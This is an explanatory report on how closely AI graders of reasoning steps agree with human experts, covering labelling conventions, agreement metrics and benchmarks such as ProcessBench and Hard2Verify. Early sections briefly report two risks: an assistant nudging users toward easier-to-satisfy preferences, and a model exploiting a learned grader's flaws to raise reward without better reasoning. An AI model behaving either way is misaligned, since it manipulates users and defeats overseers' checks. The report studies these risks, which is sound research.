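# How far AI graders and human experts agree on whether reasoning steps are valid

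## What is judged, who judges it, and how agreement is measured

Step-level grading means judging each step of a written argument, not only its conclusion. Most of these arguments come from large language models, AI systems that generate text and usually write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. A grader decides whether each step is valid, meaning correct and sufficiently justified by what comes before it. Developers once paid people with relevant training for these judgements, but now get many of them from other AI models. How closely the human and AI judgements match depends a good deal on what counts as a match.

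### Why steps and not only answers

A model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a problem about a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The paper's model correctly answered that he uses 12 masks every two days, but its reasoning included the statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

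A DeepMind group trained models on grade-school word problems using either outcome-based supervision, which rewards the final answer, or process-based supervision, which gives feedback on the steps. Models that learned only from final answers got about as many answers wrong as models that learned to imitate human worked solutions (23.5% against 22.3%). But among solutions with correct answers, human raters found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of those from the answer-trained model and 11.4% of those from the imitation-trained model. These rates are noisy. The 19.8% is an average over raters, and it falls to 7.9% if both raters must see an error and rises to 31.7% if one is enough.

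Uesato and colleagues also made a safety argument that word problems could not test. An assistant rewarded for the total satisfaction its users report has an incentive to nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action by itself, a later shift in their preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it, so training does not encourage such actions, though it does not rule them out. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, called process supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards a line of reasoning that people endorse. Their team at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels on steps (the PRM800K dataset) and trained a grader that picked out a correct solution for 78.2% of a sample of competition-style problems. They left open whether the benefits would carry over beyond mathematics.

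Both arguments depend on a competent judge endorsing the steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes human step annotation as reliable but expensive and hard to scale, and Lightman and colleagues had already used their largest grader in place of people in their smaller experiments. When an AI grader does the endorsing, the safety case holds only to the extent that the grader accepts what a careful person would accept. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly against a learned grader can exploit the grader's systematic flaws, raising its reward without improving its reasoning.

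A verdict on a step applies only to the written text. Uesato and colleagues caution that the written steps may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

### Critics and process reward models

One of the two main kinds of AI grader is the critic, a general language model prompted to read a solution and report its errors in words. In *ProcessBench*, for example, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked critics to return the number of the earliest paragraph containing an error. A critic needs no special training for this task and can reason at length before answering.

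A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step of a solution. The PRM of Lightman and colleagues outputs a probability that a step is correct at the end of each step. To rank whole solutions, they multiplied these probabilities, so ten steps at 0.95 each give a solution score of about 0.60. Judging a single step valid or invalid requires a threshold. Raising it makes the PRM reject more invalid steps but also more valid ones, so a PRM's published result depends partly on the threshold. What the PRM learns depends heavily on its training labels, which come from human annotators or automatic procedures.

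The two kinds now overlap, since some newer PRMs are generative and write out their judgement as text. Both predict whether a step is valid. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts this with a programmatic check, such as a test that a step's output has the declared type, which requires no learned judgement. Few steps of ordinary written argument can be checked that way. PRMs have spread well beyond mathematics. *BioPRM* (2026) cites versions for science and medicine and adds one for laboratory protocols in biology.

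### One solution under three conventions

To compare a grader with an expert, both need a rule for how to judge the steps after an error. For example, a model is asked how much change Mara gets if she buys four pens at 3 dollars each and six notebooks at 5 dollars each, and pays with three 20-dollar notes. The correct answer is 18 dollars. The model writes the five steps below and makes a mistake in the second.

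| Step | First error only | Dependent steps count as invalid | Each step on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12. | valid | valid | valid |
| 2. The notebooks cost 6 × 5 = 35. | **invalid** | **invalid** | **invalid** |
| 3. Together they cost 12 + 35 = 47. | no label | **invalid** | valid |
| 4. The notes are worth 3 × 20 = 60. | no label | valid | valid |
| 5. The change is 60 − 47 = 13. | no label | **invalid** | valid |

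Suppose one rater counts steps that depend on an earlier error as invalid, and a second judges each step on its own. They agree on steps 1, 2 and 4 but disagree on steps 3 and 5, which is 60% agreement. Neither has made a mistake, and both would say that the notebooks cost 30 and that everything based on 35 is wrong. If they were asked only for the first error, they would agree completely.

Zheng and colleagues chose the first-error task, in which graders look only for the first wrong step, because the correctness of later steps is debatable. For example, a later step may use sound algebra but start from x = 2 when x should be 3. Lightman and colleagues also stopped at the first bad step, partly to keep labelling costs down, since one mistake is enough to reject a solution. This approach doesn't measure how a grader treats the remaining steps.

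Studies that do label the steps after the first error use different rules. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, follow the strict practice of mathematics competitions, where any step derived from a mistake is itself incorrect. Uesato and colleagues used a stricter rule. Their annotators marked the first major mistake, and every step from there on was labelled "incorrect", because the labels record whether the solution *so far* is right. Under that rule even step 4 of the shop problem fails, though it has nothing to do with notebooks, and agreement with the rater who judges each step on its own drops to 40%. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AudioProcessBench*, a test of reasoning about sound recordings, are more lenient and penalise a later step only if it introduces a new error, adopts the old one as fact or actively reinforces the mistaken path. In *Beyond the First Error*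 (2025), a step that corrects the mistake, or starts afresh without error, counts as correct again.

Labels can keep both pieces of information. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) first link each step to its premises, meaning the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. They then call a step with its own flaw a "native error", and a step that is sound in itself but has an incorrect premise an "accumulation error". In the shop problem, step 2 is a native error and steps 3 and 5 are accumulation errors. A reader can convert these labels to any of the three conventions.

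Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether models could apply the distinction to flawed solutions to grade-school problems. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the definitions and the whole solution up to the step in question. It identified 96% of the correct steps and 48% of the native errors, but only 13% of the accumulation errors. The figure for accumulation errors rose to 45% when the model was given only each step's premises as context and a simple search along the links between steps found the inherited errors. The reference labels came mostly from another OpenAI model, o1-preview, so these figures do not directly measure agreement with experts (two of the researchers checked 71 cases and found problems with five error labels). Still, they suggest that writing the convention into the prompt is not enough to make a grader follow it. A poor score against strict labels may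 therefore reflect both missing the original error and failing to mark the later steps that depend on it.

Even the location of the first error depends on how a study defines an error. Suppose the model had written "no, 6 × 5 is 30" straight after step 2 and finished with 18. Annotators for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) had to mark the earliest step that asserts something false, even if the claim was exploratory, so they would presumably mark step 2. *InT* (2026) looks for the first *critical* error. An error is critical only if the solution never later corrects or disputes it, so this solution has none.

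Studies also differ in how bad a step must be to count as invalid. Lightman and colleagues told their labellers to reject unreasonable steps as well as incorrect ones, and offered a third label, "neutral", for ambiguous cases such as a technically valid step that is a poor suggestion. Anyone using the data then has to decide whether to count neutral steps as valid. Pandit and colleagues require every lemma a step invokes to be correctly stated and applied, so a true claim with too little justification fails.

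### Measuring agreement

Once the experts and the grader follow the same convention, their judgments can be compared using four counts. Let *a* be the number of steps that both accept, *b* the number that only the grader accepts, *c* the number that only the experts accept, and *d* the number that both reject. *N* is the total number of steps.

In a hypothetical set of 100 steps, experts accept 90 and reject 10. Grader A accepts all 100. Grader B rejects 6 of the 10 invalid steps but also wrongly rejects 6 valid ones.

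| | Formula | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | a, b, c, d | 90, 10, 0, 0 | 84, 4, 6, 6 |
| Raw agreement (p_o) | (a + d) / N | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | a / (a + c) | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| True negative rate (TNR) | d / (b + d) | 0 | 0.60 |
| Balanced F1 | 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR) | 0 | 0.73 |
| Cohen's kappa | (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) | 0 | 0.49 |
| PABAK | 2 × p_o − 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

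Raw agreement is the same for Grader A, which checked none of the steps, as for a grader that found most of the errors.

TPR and TNR show the difference because TPR covers only the steps experts accept and TNR only the steps they reject. The leniency rate is 1 − TNR, and the harshness rate is 1 − TPR. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of TPR and TNR, so it is low if either is low. The F1 score more common in machine learning instead combines TPR with precision, the share of accepted steps that are valid. With "valid" as the positive class, grader A would score 0.947 on ordinary F1 and grader B 0.944, even though grader A does not examine the steps.

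Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for the agreement two raters would reach by chance, given how often each says "valid". Chance agreement is p_e = [(a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d)] / N². The experts accept 90% of steps and grader B accepts 88%. Two independent raters with those rates would both accept a step 79.2% of the time (0.90 × 0.88) and both reject it 1.2% of the time (0.10 × 0.12), so p_e is 0.804. Grader B's kappa is then (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.49. Grader A's chance agreement is 0.90, the same as its raw agreement, so its kappa is 0. Unlike TPR and TNR, kappa treats both raters alike, so it is the natural choice for comparing two experts when neither is the reference.

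But kappa also changes with the mix of valid and invalid steps, even when the grader stays the same. If grader B's TPR and TNR are fixed and half the steps are valid, raw agreement falls to 0.77 and kappa rises to 0.53. If 98% of the steps are valid, raw agreement rises to 0.93 and kappa drops to 0.22. Balanced F1 is 0.73 throughout. Comparing kappas from datasets with different shares of errors can therefore be misleading.

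Prevalence-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, addresses this problem. It sets chance agreement at one half, as if valid and invalid verdicts were equally common, so for two categories it equals twice the raw agreement minus 1. This stops a lopsided dataset from lowering the score of two raters who rarely differ. But PABAK is only raw agreement on another scale, and it gives graders A and B the same 0.80, so it is useful mainly alongside kappa.

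When most steps are valid, raw agreement alone is weak evidence that a grader can find errors, because a grader that accepts every step will still match most of the labels. Such a grader would reach 73% agreement on PRM800K, about 59% on AudioProcessBench and 58% on Hard2Verify, since those are the shares of labelled steps that are correct. It would reach 99.8% on a set of logic exercises in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025), where a program assigned the labels and only 0.2% of steps are incorrect. Older agreement figures need the same caution. Uesato and colleagues reported that a reward model trained only on final answers matched human-derived step labels on 85% of steps, compared with 77% for the answer-based labels it was trained on. The 85% figure doesn't show how many of the invalid steps the model caught.

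In the first-error task, each item is a whole solution, so TPR is the share of fully valid solutions that the grader passes. TNR is the share of flawed solutions in which the grader names the same first invalid step as the experts. A grader that rejects Mara's solution but names step 3 as the first error gets no credit. The first-error task is harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict on each step, and scores from the two tasks are not interchangeable.

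The labelling convention affects all of these numbers because it changes both the verdicts and the share of valid steps. Mara's solution has two valid steps out of five if steps that depend on an error count as invalid, and four out of five if each step is judged on its own. The two raters who applied one rule each have a kappa of 0.29, even though both found the slip in step 2.

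## How often experts agree with one another

A grader's agreement with expert labels is hard to interpret without knowing how often a second expert would agree with them. If two experts give the same verdict on 80% of steps, a grader that matches one of them on 80% is doing about as well as the other expert, but it would be doing poorly if the experts agreed on 99%.

### How ProcessBench got its labels

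Much of the evidence on step-level judgement in mathematics comes from the labelling of ProcessBench, the first-error benchmark. Zheng and colleagues took problems from four public test sets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (mostly Olympiad problems). Twelve open models wrote the solutions but split them into paragraphs very unevenly, so the team had another model divide each solution again into steps of similar size. Where the steps divide affects agreement, because two annotators who notice the same mistake may name different steps if it crosses a boundary.

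The annotators had doctoral-level mathematical expertise and had to pass an examination and complete a tutorial. They still hesitated when looking for errors in solutions to the harder problems if they were unsure of the right approach. The team therefore gave them the reference solution and answer to each problem, but still told them to check the model's work step by step. The agreement figures are therefore for experts who had reference solutions and answers, unlike the critics later tested on the same model-written solutions.

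Three experts first judged each solution. If they did not all name the same step or all report no error, the team added a fourth annotator and, if needed, a fifth, stopping once three verdicts matched. If no three of the five verdicts matched, the team discarded the solution. This removed about 30% of solutions, and the table covers the remaining 3,400.

| Problem set | Final label | Solutions | First three annotators agreed | Needed a fifth annotator |
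|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | no error | 193 | 95.9% | 0.5% |
| GSM8K | error | 207 | 66.7% | 12.1% |
| MATH | no error | 406 | 91.9% | 3.4% |
| MATH | error | 594 | 59.4% | 16.2% |
| OlympiadBench | no error | 339 | 85.0% | 5.9% |
| OlympiadBench | error | 661 | 52.8% | 23.1% |
| Omni-MATH | no error | 241 | 80.1% | 6.2% |
| Omni-MATH | error | 759 | 47.8% | 26.6% |

Weighted by the number of solutions in each row, the first three annotators agreed unanimously on 66% of the solutions the team kept (88% of sound solutions and 54% of erroneous ones). They cannot have been unanimous on the solutions discarded for lack of consensus, so they agreed on about 46% of everything annotated (0.70 × 0.66). Three mathematically trained people with the answer key therefore failed to reach the same verdict on more than half of the solutions.

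Unanimity among three people is a stricter test than the ones graders face, but the stopping rule makes it possible to estimate how often a single annotator matched the final label. When a fourth annotator settled a case, exactly two of the first three had given the winning verdict. When it took a fifth, either one or two of them had. An initial annotator therefore matched the final label on an estimated 95% to 96% of the sound solutions and 78% to 85% of the erroneous ones. Treated as TPR and TNR, those rates give a balanced F1 between 0.85 and 0.90. The best critic in the original 2024 evaluation was already within that range, at 0.88. The estimate is biased in the annotators' favor because each one's vote helped decide the label.

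### Why sound solutions are easier to agree on

Annotators who all know that a solution is flawed can still place the error at different steps, whereas a sound solution has only one correct verdict. For a flawed solution with nine steps, annotators can choose from ten answers (one for each step, plus "no error").

Suppose a solution to a geometry problem says in step 2, "take the triangle to be isosceles", and in step 5 states its conclusion for all triangles. One annotator marks step 2 as an unwarranted assumption. Another marks step 5, reasoning that considering a special case is harmless until the solution generalises from it. ProcessBench's definition of an error covers both unwarranted assumptions and missing justifications, so either choice is defensible. The published figures do not separate disagreements of this kind from disagreements over whether the solution had an error at all.

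Some of the high agreement that solutions are sound could also come from annotators missing the same errors. Annotators who overlook an error all report "no error", while those who object mistakenly tend to flag different steps.

Final answers can reveal some errors that the annotators all missed. Zheng and colleagues removed every solution that the annotators had passed but whose final answer was wrong according to the reference. These made up less than 1% of cases, mostly on Olympiad-level problems, which suggests that the annotators rarely missed the same error where this could be detected. A correct final answer cannot reveal a missed error, however, and on hard problems it is weak evidence that the steps are valid. Among solutions with correct answers, the annotators found an error in 3.5% of those from GSM8K, 18.8% from MATH, 32.2% from OlympiadBench and 51.8% from Omni-MATH.

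### What the discarded solutions would have shown

The team had little choice about dropping solutions with no majority verdict, but dropping them makes agreement look higher in every later comparison. No verdict on a discarded solution had the support of more than two of the five annotators, so no grader could have agreed with more than 40% of them. On the retained solutions, the final label matched an average of 89% of the annotators' verdicts. Across both groups, a grader with a perfect score on ProcessBench would agree with a randomly chosen annotator on at most about 74% of the solutions sent out for labelling (0.70 × 0.89 + 0.30 × 0.40).

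About 15% of the retained labels are less certain because they were decided by three votes to two. A grader that sides with the minority on one of these solutions loses as much credit as one that rejects a proof everyone accepted.

The effect of discarding solutions that experts disagreed on depends on why they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may include particularly hard problems, which could bias the benchmark, but add that these may have been too hard for their annotators. In that case, discarding them removed mostly noise. But if the experts understood the solutions and disagreed about whether a step needed more support, discarding them removed the cases that test how much support a grader requires. The labels don't show why the experts disagreed, because annotators were not asked for the type of error. Studies that recorded mathematicians' reasons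 are more informative.

### Do mathematicians agree that a proof is valid?

Researchers in mathematics education have given the same argument to several mathematicians and asked whether it is a valid proof. These experiments used whole arguments, most of them short.

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, had eight research-active mathematicians think aloud while judging eight arguments in number theory. None of them did research in that field. Four of the arguments were short attempts to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then n is too, and were presented as students' work. The other four were longer and were presented as arguments a mathematician might submit to an expository journal.

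All eight mathematicians agreed about the arguments with outright errors. They rejected two of the student arguments, one of which assumed its own conclusion, and an invalid argument that Weber had deliberately included among the longer ones. Its conclusion was that every number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same, but 21 = 3 × 7 is a counterexample. Seven accepted the one valid student proof, and the eighth objected to its awkward opening lines. No one rejected any of the longer valid proofs, but some mathematicians hesitated. Four accepted a proof about perfect numbers, three could not decide, and one called it "probably valid".

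The eight mathematicians seriously disagreed about only one argument. In essence, it goes from n² = 3x to n·n = 3x, and then to the conclusion that 3 divides n. The last step is true, but it depends on an unstated theorem that a prime dividing a product must divide one of the factors. All eight noticed that the theorem was missing. Five called the argument invalid, two called it valid, and one said it depended on whether the student's class had already proved the theorem. One of the five reasoned that the exercise would be silly if the class already had the theorem, so the student could not have been entitled to use it.

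Counting pairs of mathematicians who agree gives a figure closer to the agreement rates in labelling studies. Across the four student arguments, 79% of pairs gave the same verdict, but only 39% did on the argument with the missing theorem. These figures are illustrative at best, since they come from eight people at one regional university judging four very short texts, but they show how one debatable gap can lower an otherwise high average.

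In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge one purported proof in undergraduate calculus and found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it kept their verdict after seeing a reason others had given for rejecting it. The researchers concluded that contemporary mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity.

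In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians whether five arguments qualified as proofs. They found strong consensus on typical proofs that used standard methods of inference, but opinion divided over a visual argument and a computer-assisted one. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that 62% accepted the computer-assisted argument and 39% accepted the visual one, with over 98% agreement on the other three. The mathematicians surveyed regarded the two contested arguments as atypical and knew that many colleagues might judge them differently.

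The two results are compatible if agreement depends mainly on which arguments a researcher selects. Mathematicians agree almost completely about a standard proof with no debatable gap, and about a plainly false step. They disagree when an argument omits something that one reader can supply and another thinks the author should have written down. Neither experiment shows how often model-written solutions contain such gaps. If they are common, that could explain the low rate of unanimous agreement in ProcessBench, but so could annotators missing errors or disagreeing about where an error occurs.

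### Overlooking an error and applying a different standard

Experts can disagree about a step because one of them missed something or because they want different amounts of justification for it. More time or another annotator should help with an oversight but will not resolve a dispute over standards, because extra annotators only show which standard is more popular. A written rule about what a solution may take for granted would help more in those cases.

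The disagreement over the student argument in Weber's study was clearly about standards, because everyone had noticed the gap. The calculus experiment also suggests a difference in standards. If the mathematicians who accepted the proof had missed the flaw, hearing about it should have changed many of their minds. The experiment does not completely rule out oversight, though, because people tend to defend a verdict once they have given it.

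Experts could still overlook errors, given how they check individual steps. Weber counted 225 cases in which a mathematician read an assertion that could reasonably be judged. The reader accepted it at once and without comment in 122 cases (54%), was unsure at first but found a reason to accept it in 77, rejected it in 20, and could not decide in 6.

The 77 cases of initial doubt show how mathematicians came to judge a step valid. They constructed what amounted to a proof of the step in only 15 cases. In 33 cases they relied on informal reasoning about the objects involved, and in 19 they relied on examples. Six of those 19 acceptances followed a failed search for a counterexample, and two rested on a single example. One mathematician accepted a general claim about even powers of 3 after working out that 3² + 1 = 10 and saying "that seems fine".

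That claim is true, and Weber does not treat such shortcuts as careless. The mathematicians may have seen how to turn an example into a general argument, or they may have wanted only enough confidence to continue. They also spent no more than twenty minutes on any one proof. But an expert label of "valid" often means only that a step looked right to someone who knew the subject, not that the expert verified it. An AI grader that rejects such a step may have found something the expert never checked.

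Experts' standards also depend on who they think wrote the proof. Six of Weber's eight mathematicians said they would not check a colleague's proof in the same way as a student's. Four said they would be more inclined to assume that a dubious step was wrong if a student had written it, and one said that giving students the same benefit of the doubt as colleagues would mean never finishing the grading. Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians evaluations of proof*, tested this with nine mathematicians and six arguments, and found that identical arguments received different judgements depending on their supposed author. Because a language model is neither a student nor a colleague, each annotator has to decide how much benefit of the doubt its solutions deserve, unless the instructions specify this.

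Experts can disagree about the rigour of even a published proof. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) showed 112 mathematicians, 47 of them doctoral students, a short proof from a well-known collection of elegant proofs. The mathematicians rated how well twenty adjectives described it, including "rigorous", "precise", "careful" and "meticulous". Their scores for precision varied widely. Inglis and Aberdein sorted the participants into three groups by their overall pattern of ratings. The largest group (51 people) rated the proof's precision high, and the other two (61 people in all) rated it low. They were not judging validity, and someone can accept a proof while finding it less than meticulous. But graders who must decide whether a step is "sufficiently justified" use much the same sense of precision.

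A binary label hides differences of degree. In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs* (Moore, 2016), four mathematicians scored six undergraduate proofs out of 10 points. On such a scale, a marker can take off a point or two for a missing theorem. An annotator who has to choose between "valid" and "invalid" must either ignore the gap or fail the step, so two people with nearly identical opinions can give opposite labels.

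### Agreement on the actions of tool-using agents

Outside mathematics, *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides step labels for agents, which are language models that act by calling tools such as search engines and command lines. It contains 8,509 labelled steps from 1,000 trajectories, or records of agents at work. The tasks range from answering questions with web searches to handling customer-service conversations.

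Annotators give each step one of three labels: +1 if it is correct and moves the task forward, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little (for instance, when a valid web address returns an error), and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. After a mistake, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or turns to an unrelated part of the task. The neutral label means annotators don't have to call necessary trial and error a success or a failure, but it also adds another distinction they can disagree about.

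Two annotators, each with at least a computer science degree and a year's experience of working with language models, labelled each trajectory independently. They agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.767, and settled the rest by discussion. From those two figures, the agreement expected by chance is about 53%, so the high raw agreement is not merely the result of one label dominating the data. The strongest of the 20 models tested, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview in its thinking mode, matched the final human labels on 81.6% of steps.

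The 89.1% agreement rate is for pairs of people labelling single steps, while the 66% unanimity in ProcessBench is for trios judging whole solutions, so the difference doesn't show that agents are easier to judge. If disagreements fell independently on 10.9% of steps, two annotators would label an average trajectory of 8.5 steps identically only about 37% of the time. The real share is probably higher, because the rule for dependent steps makes disagreements cluster. The rule also makes agreements cluster. Once two people agree that step 3 is a mistake, their labels for the steps that depend on it largely follow, and each matching label counts towards the agreement rate. The 8,509 steps therefore contain far fewer than 8,509 separate judgements.

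Pilot studies had shown that some tasks were ambiguous enough to reduce consistency, so Fan and colleagues gave the annotators official solutions and labels produced by three language models, with instructions to verify every step independently. People who see the same suggestions may agree partly because of them. The researchers believe the annotators remained independent, since the final labels matched those of the three models on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps. That rules out wholesale copying, but the suggestions could still have swayed annotators on the doubtful steps, especially where the three models agreed.

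A separate group later relabelled 100 of the trajectories without seeing the models' labels, and matched the original labels on 84.06% of steps. Fan and colleagues take the modest drop from 89.1% as a sign that the models' suggestions made the work easier more than they biased it. But the 89.1% is agreement between two individuals, while the 84.06% is agreement with labels that two people had already discussed and corrected, which should be easier to match. The drop could therefore reflect some bias from the suggestions, noisier work by people who had less help, or both. 84% is probably the better guide to how often annotators agree when they judge agents without AI suggestions.

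## Critics tested on expert-labelled steps

The most direct way to test a critic is to give it a solution that experts have labelled, withhold the labels, and compare its verdicts with theirs. The first benchmarks of this kind, BIG-Bench Mistake and MR-GSM8K, came out in 2023, but for a while the material was easy or scarce. MR-GSM8K uses grade-school problems. PRM800K has harder ones, but Zheng and colleagues counted only 90 complete solutions in its test data, because the rest stop at the first bad step.

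Most of the evidence comes from two later benchmarks, ProcessBench (December 2024) and Hard2Verify (October 2025). Both papers report balanced F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested as critics, so the scores probably understate what the best critics can do now. The breakdown of the scores is more useful than their overall level.

### Scores on ProcessBench

All the critics did the first-error task, and the table gives balanced F1 for five of them.

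| Critic | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.9 | 59.4 | 46.7 | 43.0 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.9 | 5.1 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 5.1 |

OpenAI's o1-mini and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. The other three are ordinary chat models. All five do worse on Olympiad problems than on grade-school ones, but o1-mini's score drops only 11 points from GSM8K to Omni-MATH, while GPT-4o's drops 26.

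On OlympiadBench, GPT-4o located the first error in 46% of the flawed solutions and wrongly rejected 42% of the sound ones. The corresponding figures for o1-mini were 80% and 4%.

The weakest critics either rejected almost every solution or accepted almost every one. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, accepted only 1.5% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small programming model from Alibaba, accepted 99.1% of them but located only 2.1% of the errors. Their balanced F1 scores were 2.8 and 4.1, respectively.

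### Hard2Verify's problems and labels

Pandit and colleagues, at Salesforce, objected that the solutions in ProcessBench came from fairly weak models and mostly led to a single checkable answer. They took 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, three of the strongest models of mid-2025, to write a step-by-step proof for each problem without web search or code. After dropping unusable responses, they had 200 solutions containing 1,860 steps. Most of the questions (78.5%) are open-ended, so a critic usually can't rely on knowing the final answer.

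The published rates imply that experts accepted every step in only 42 of the 200 proofs. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figure was 4 of 72, although more than half of its steps were correct.

Turing, a company that employs mathematical experts, supplied 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. On average, a solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, which comes to about 510 hours for the whole set, or 16 minutes a step. The annotators had the official solutions and could use the internet, mathematical software and language models. Three rounds of review followed the first grading, but the paper gives no rate of agreement between annotators, so the critics' scores cannot be compared with a human figure as they can for ProcessBench.

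Besides the strict rule on steps derived from an error, the annotators had rules for less obvious faults. If a proof covers a second case with the phrase "by a similar argument", the annotator has to check that a similar argument works. If the proof omits a case entirely, no written step contains the mistake, so the annotator marks the last step. A critic that marks the step where the proof split into cases gets no credit for locating the first error, even though it has noticed the same gap.

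The critics did the first-error task and, separately, gave a verdict on every step. The paper also derives a first error from these verdicts by taking the first step the critic rejected. The table shows six of the 23 critics tested. All figures are percentages or scores out of 100, and the raw agreement column is calculated from the TPR and TNR.

| Critic | TPR, steps | TNR, steps | Balanced F1, steps | Raw agreement, steps | Balanced F1, first error asked directly | Balanced F1, first error derived |
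|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 85.8 | 88 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 78.6 | 83.1 | 84 | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 81 | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 75 | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 14.1 | 24.7 | 63 | 21.3 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 61 | 2.5 | 7.3 |

### Weaker critics accept nearly every step

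Across all 23 critics, TPR on single steps ranges from 84% to 98%, while TNR ranges from 10% to 79%. Good and bad critics therefore differ almost entirely in how many invalid steps they catch. As critics get weaker, TNR falls towards 0% and TPR rises slightly towards 100%, because a critic that accepts every step never rejects a valid one.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI chat model from 2025, agrees with the experts on 63% of steps, but a critic that accepted every step would agree on 58%. Cohen's kappa separates the critics more clearly than raw agreement does, at about 0.14 for GPT-4.1 and 0.74 for GPT-5.

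Some of the apparent leniency could come from the rule on inherited errors. The flawed solutions contain about five invalid steps each, and critics may accept steps that depend on an earlier error, despite instructions not to. Verdicts on whole solutions avoid this problem because rejecting one step is enough to fail a solution. Claude Sonnet 4 rejects 59% of flawed solutions, compared with 44% of invalid steps. GPT-4.1 accepts every step in 80% of flawed solutions, so inherited errors explain little of its leniency.

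If a developer kept only the solutions in which a critic accepted every step, using GPT-5 as the critic would leave 46 of the 200, of which 36 are fully valid by the expert labels. Using GPT-4.1 would leave 167, of which 41 are fully valid. That is 25%, only slightly more than the 21% in the unfiltered set.

GPT-5's remaining errors are mostly in locating the first invalid step. It rejected at least one step in 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but its first rejection matched the experts' first invalid step in only 107. In the other 41, it may have missed the earlier error, objected to a valid step, or blamed a different step for the same flaw. The published totals don't separate these cases.

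The strongest critics located the first error more accurately when it was derived from their verdicts on each step than when they were asked for it directly. Judging every step raised GPT-5's score by 6 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 10. Pandit and colleagues suggest that requiring a verdict on every step makes a critic inspect each one more closely. However, many weaker critics did worse when they judged every step. GPT-4.1 fell from 21.3 to 11.9, and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2 to 33.6. The choice of prompt can therefore change a model's score by more than the gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

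### Whether critics and experts did the same job

The experts had official solutions, but the critic prompts in Hard2Verify and ProcessBench contain only the problem and the solution to be checked. Even ProcessBench's annotators hesitated over hard problems until they got reference solutions. Without one, a critic may have to solve an Olympiad problem before it can tell whether an unusual step is sound.

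The ranking of critics fits that explanation. Pandit and colleagues observe that it roughly follows the models' ability to solve very hard problems, and suggest that checking may require some solving ability. If so, both benchmarks partly measure problem-solving. Critics might then agree with the experts much more often if they were given the official solution, but neither team tried this.

Hard2Verify also gave critics and annotators different instructions. Critics had to reject steps with incorrect content, steps inconsistent with the problem or with earlier steps, and steps based on an error. Annotators also had to confirm that every theorem's assumptions held, that "similar" arguments carried over and that no case was missing. A critic can therefore follow its prompt, accept a true but under-argued step and still contradict the label. This difference in standards, which is of a kind also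 found among mathematicians, partly explains critics' leniency on this benchmark, but it is unlikely to account for a critic that accepts 86% of invalid steps.

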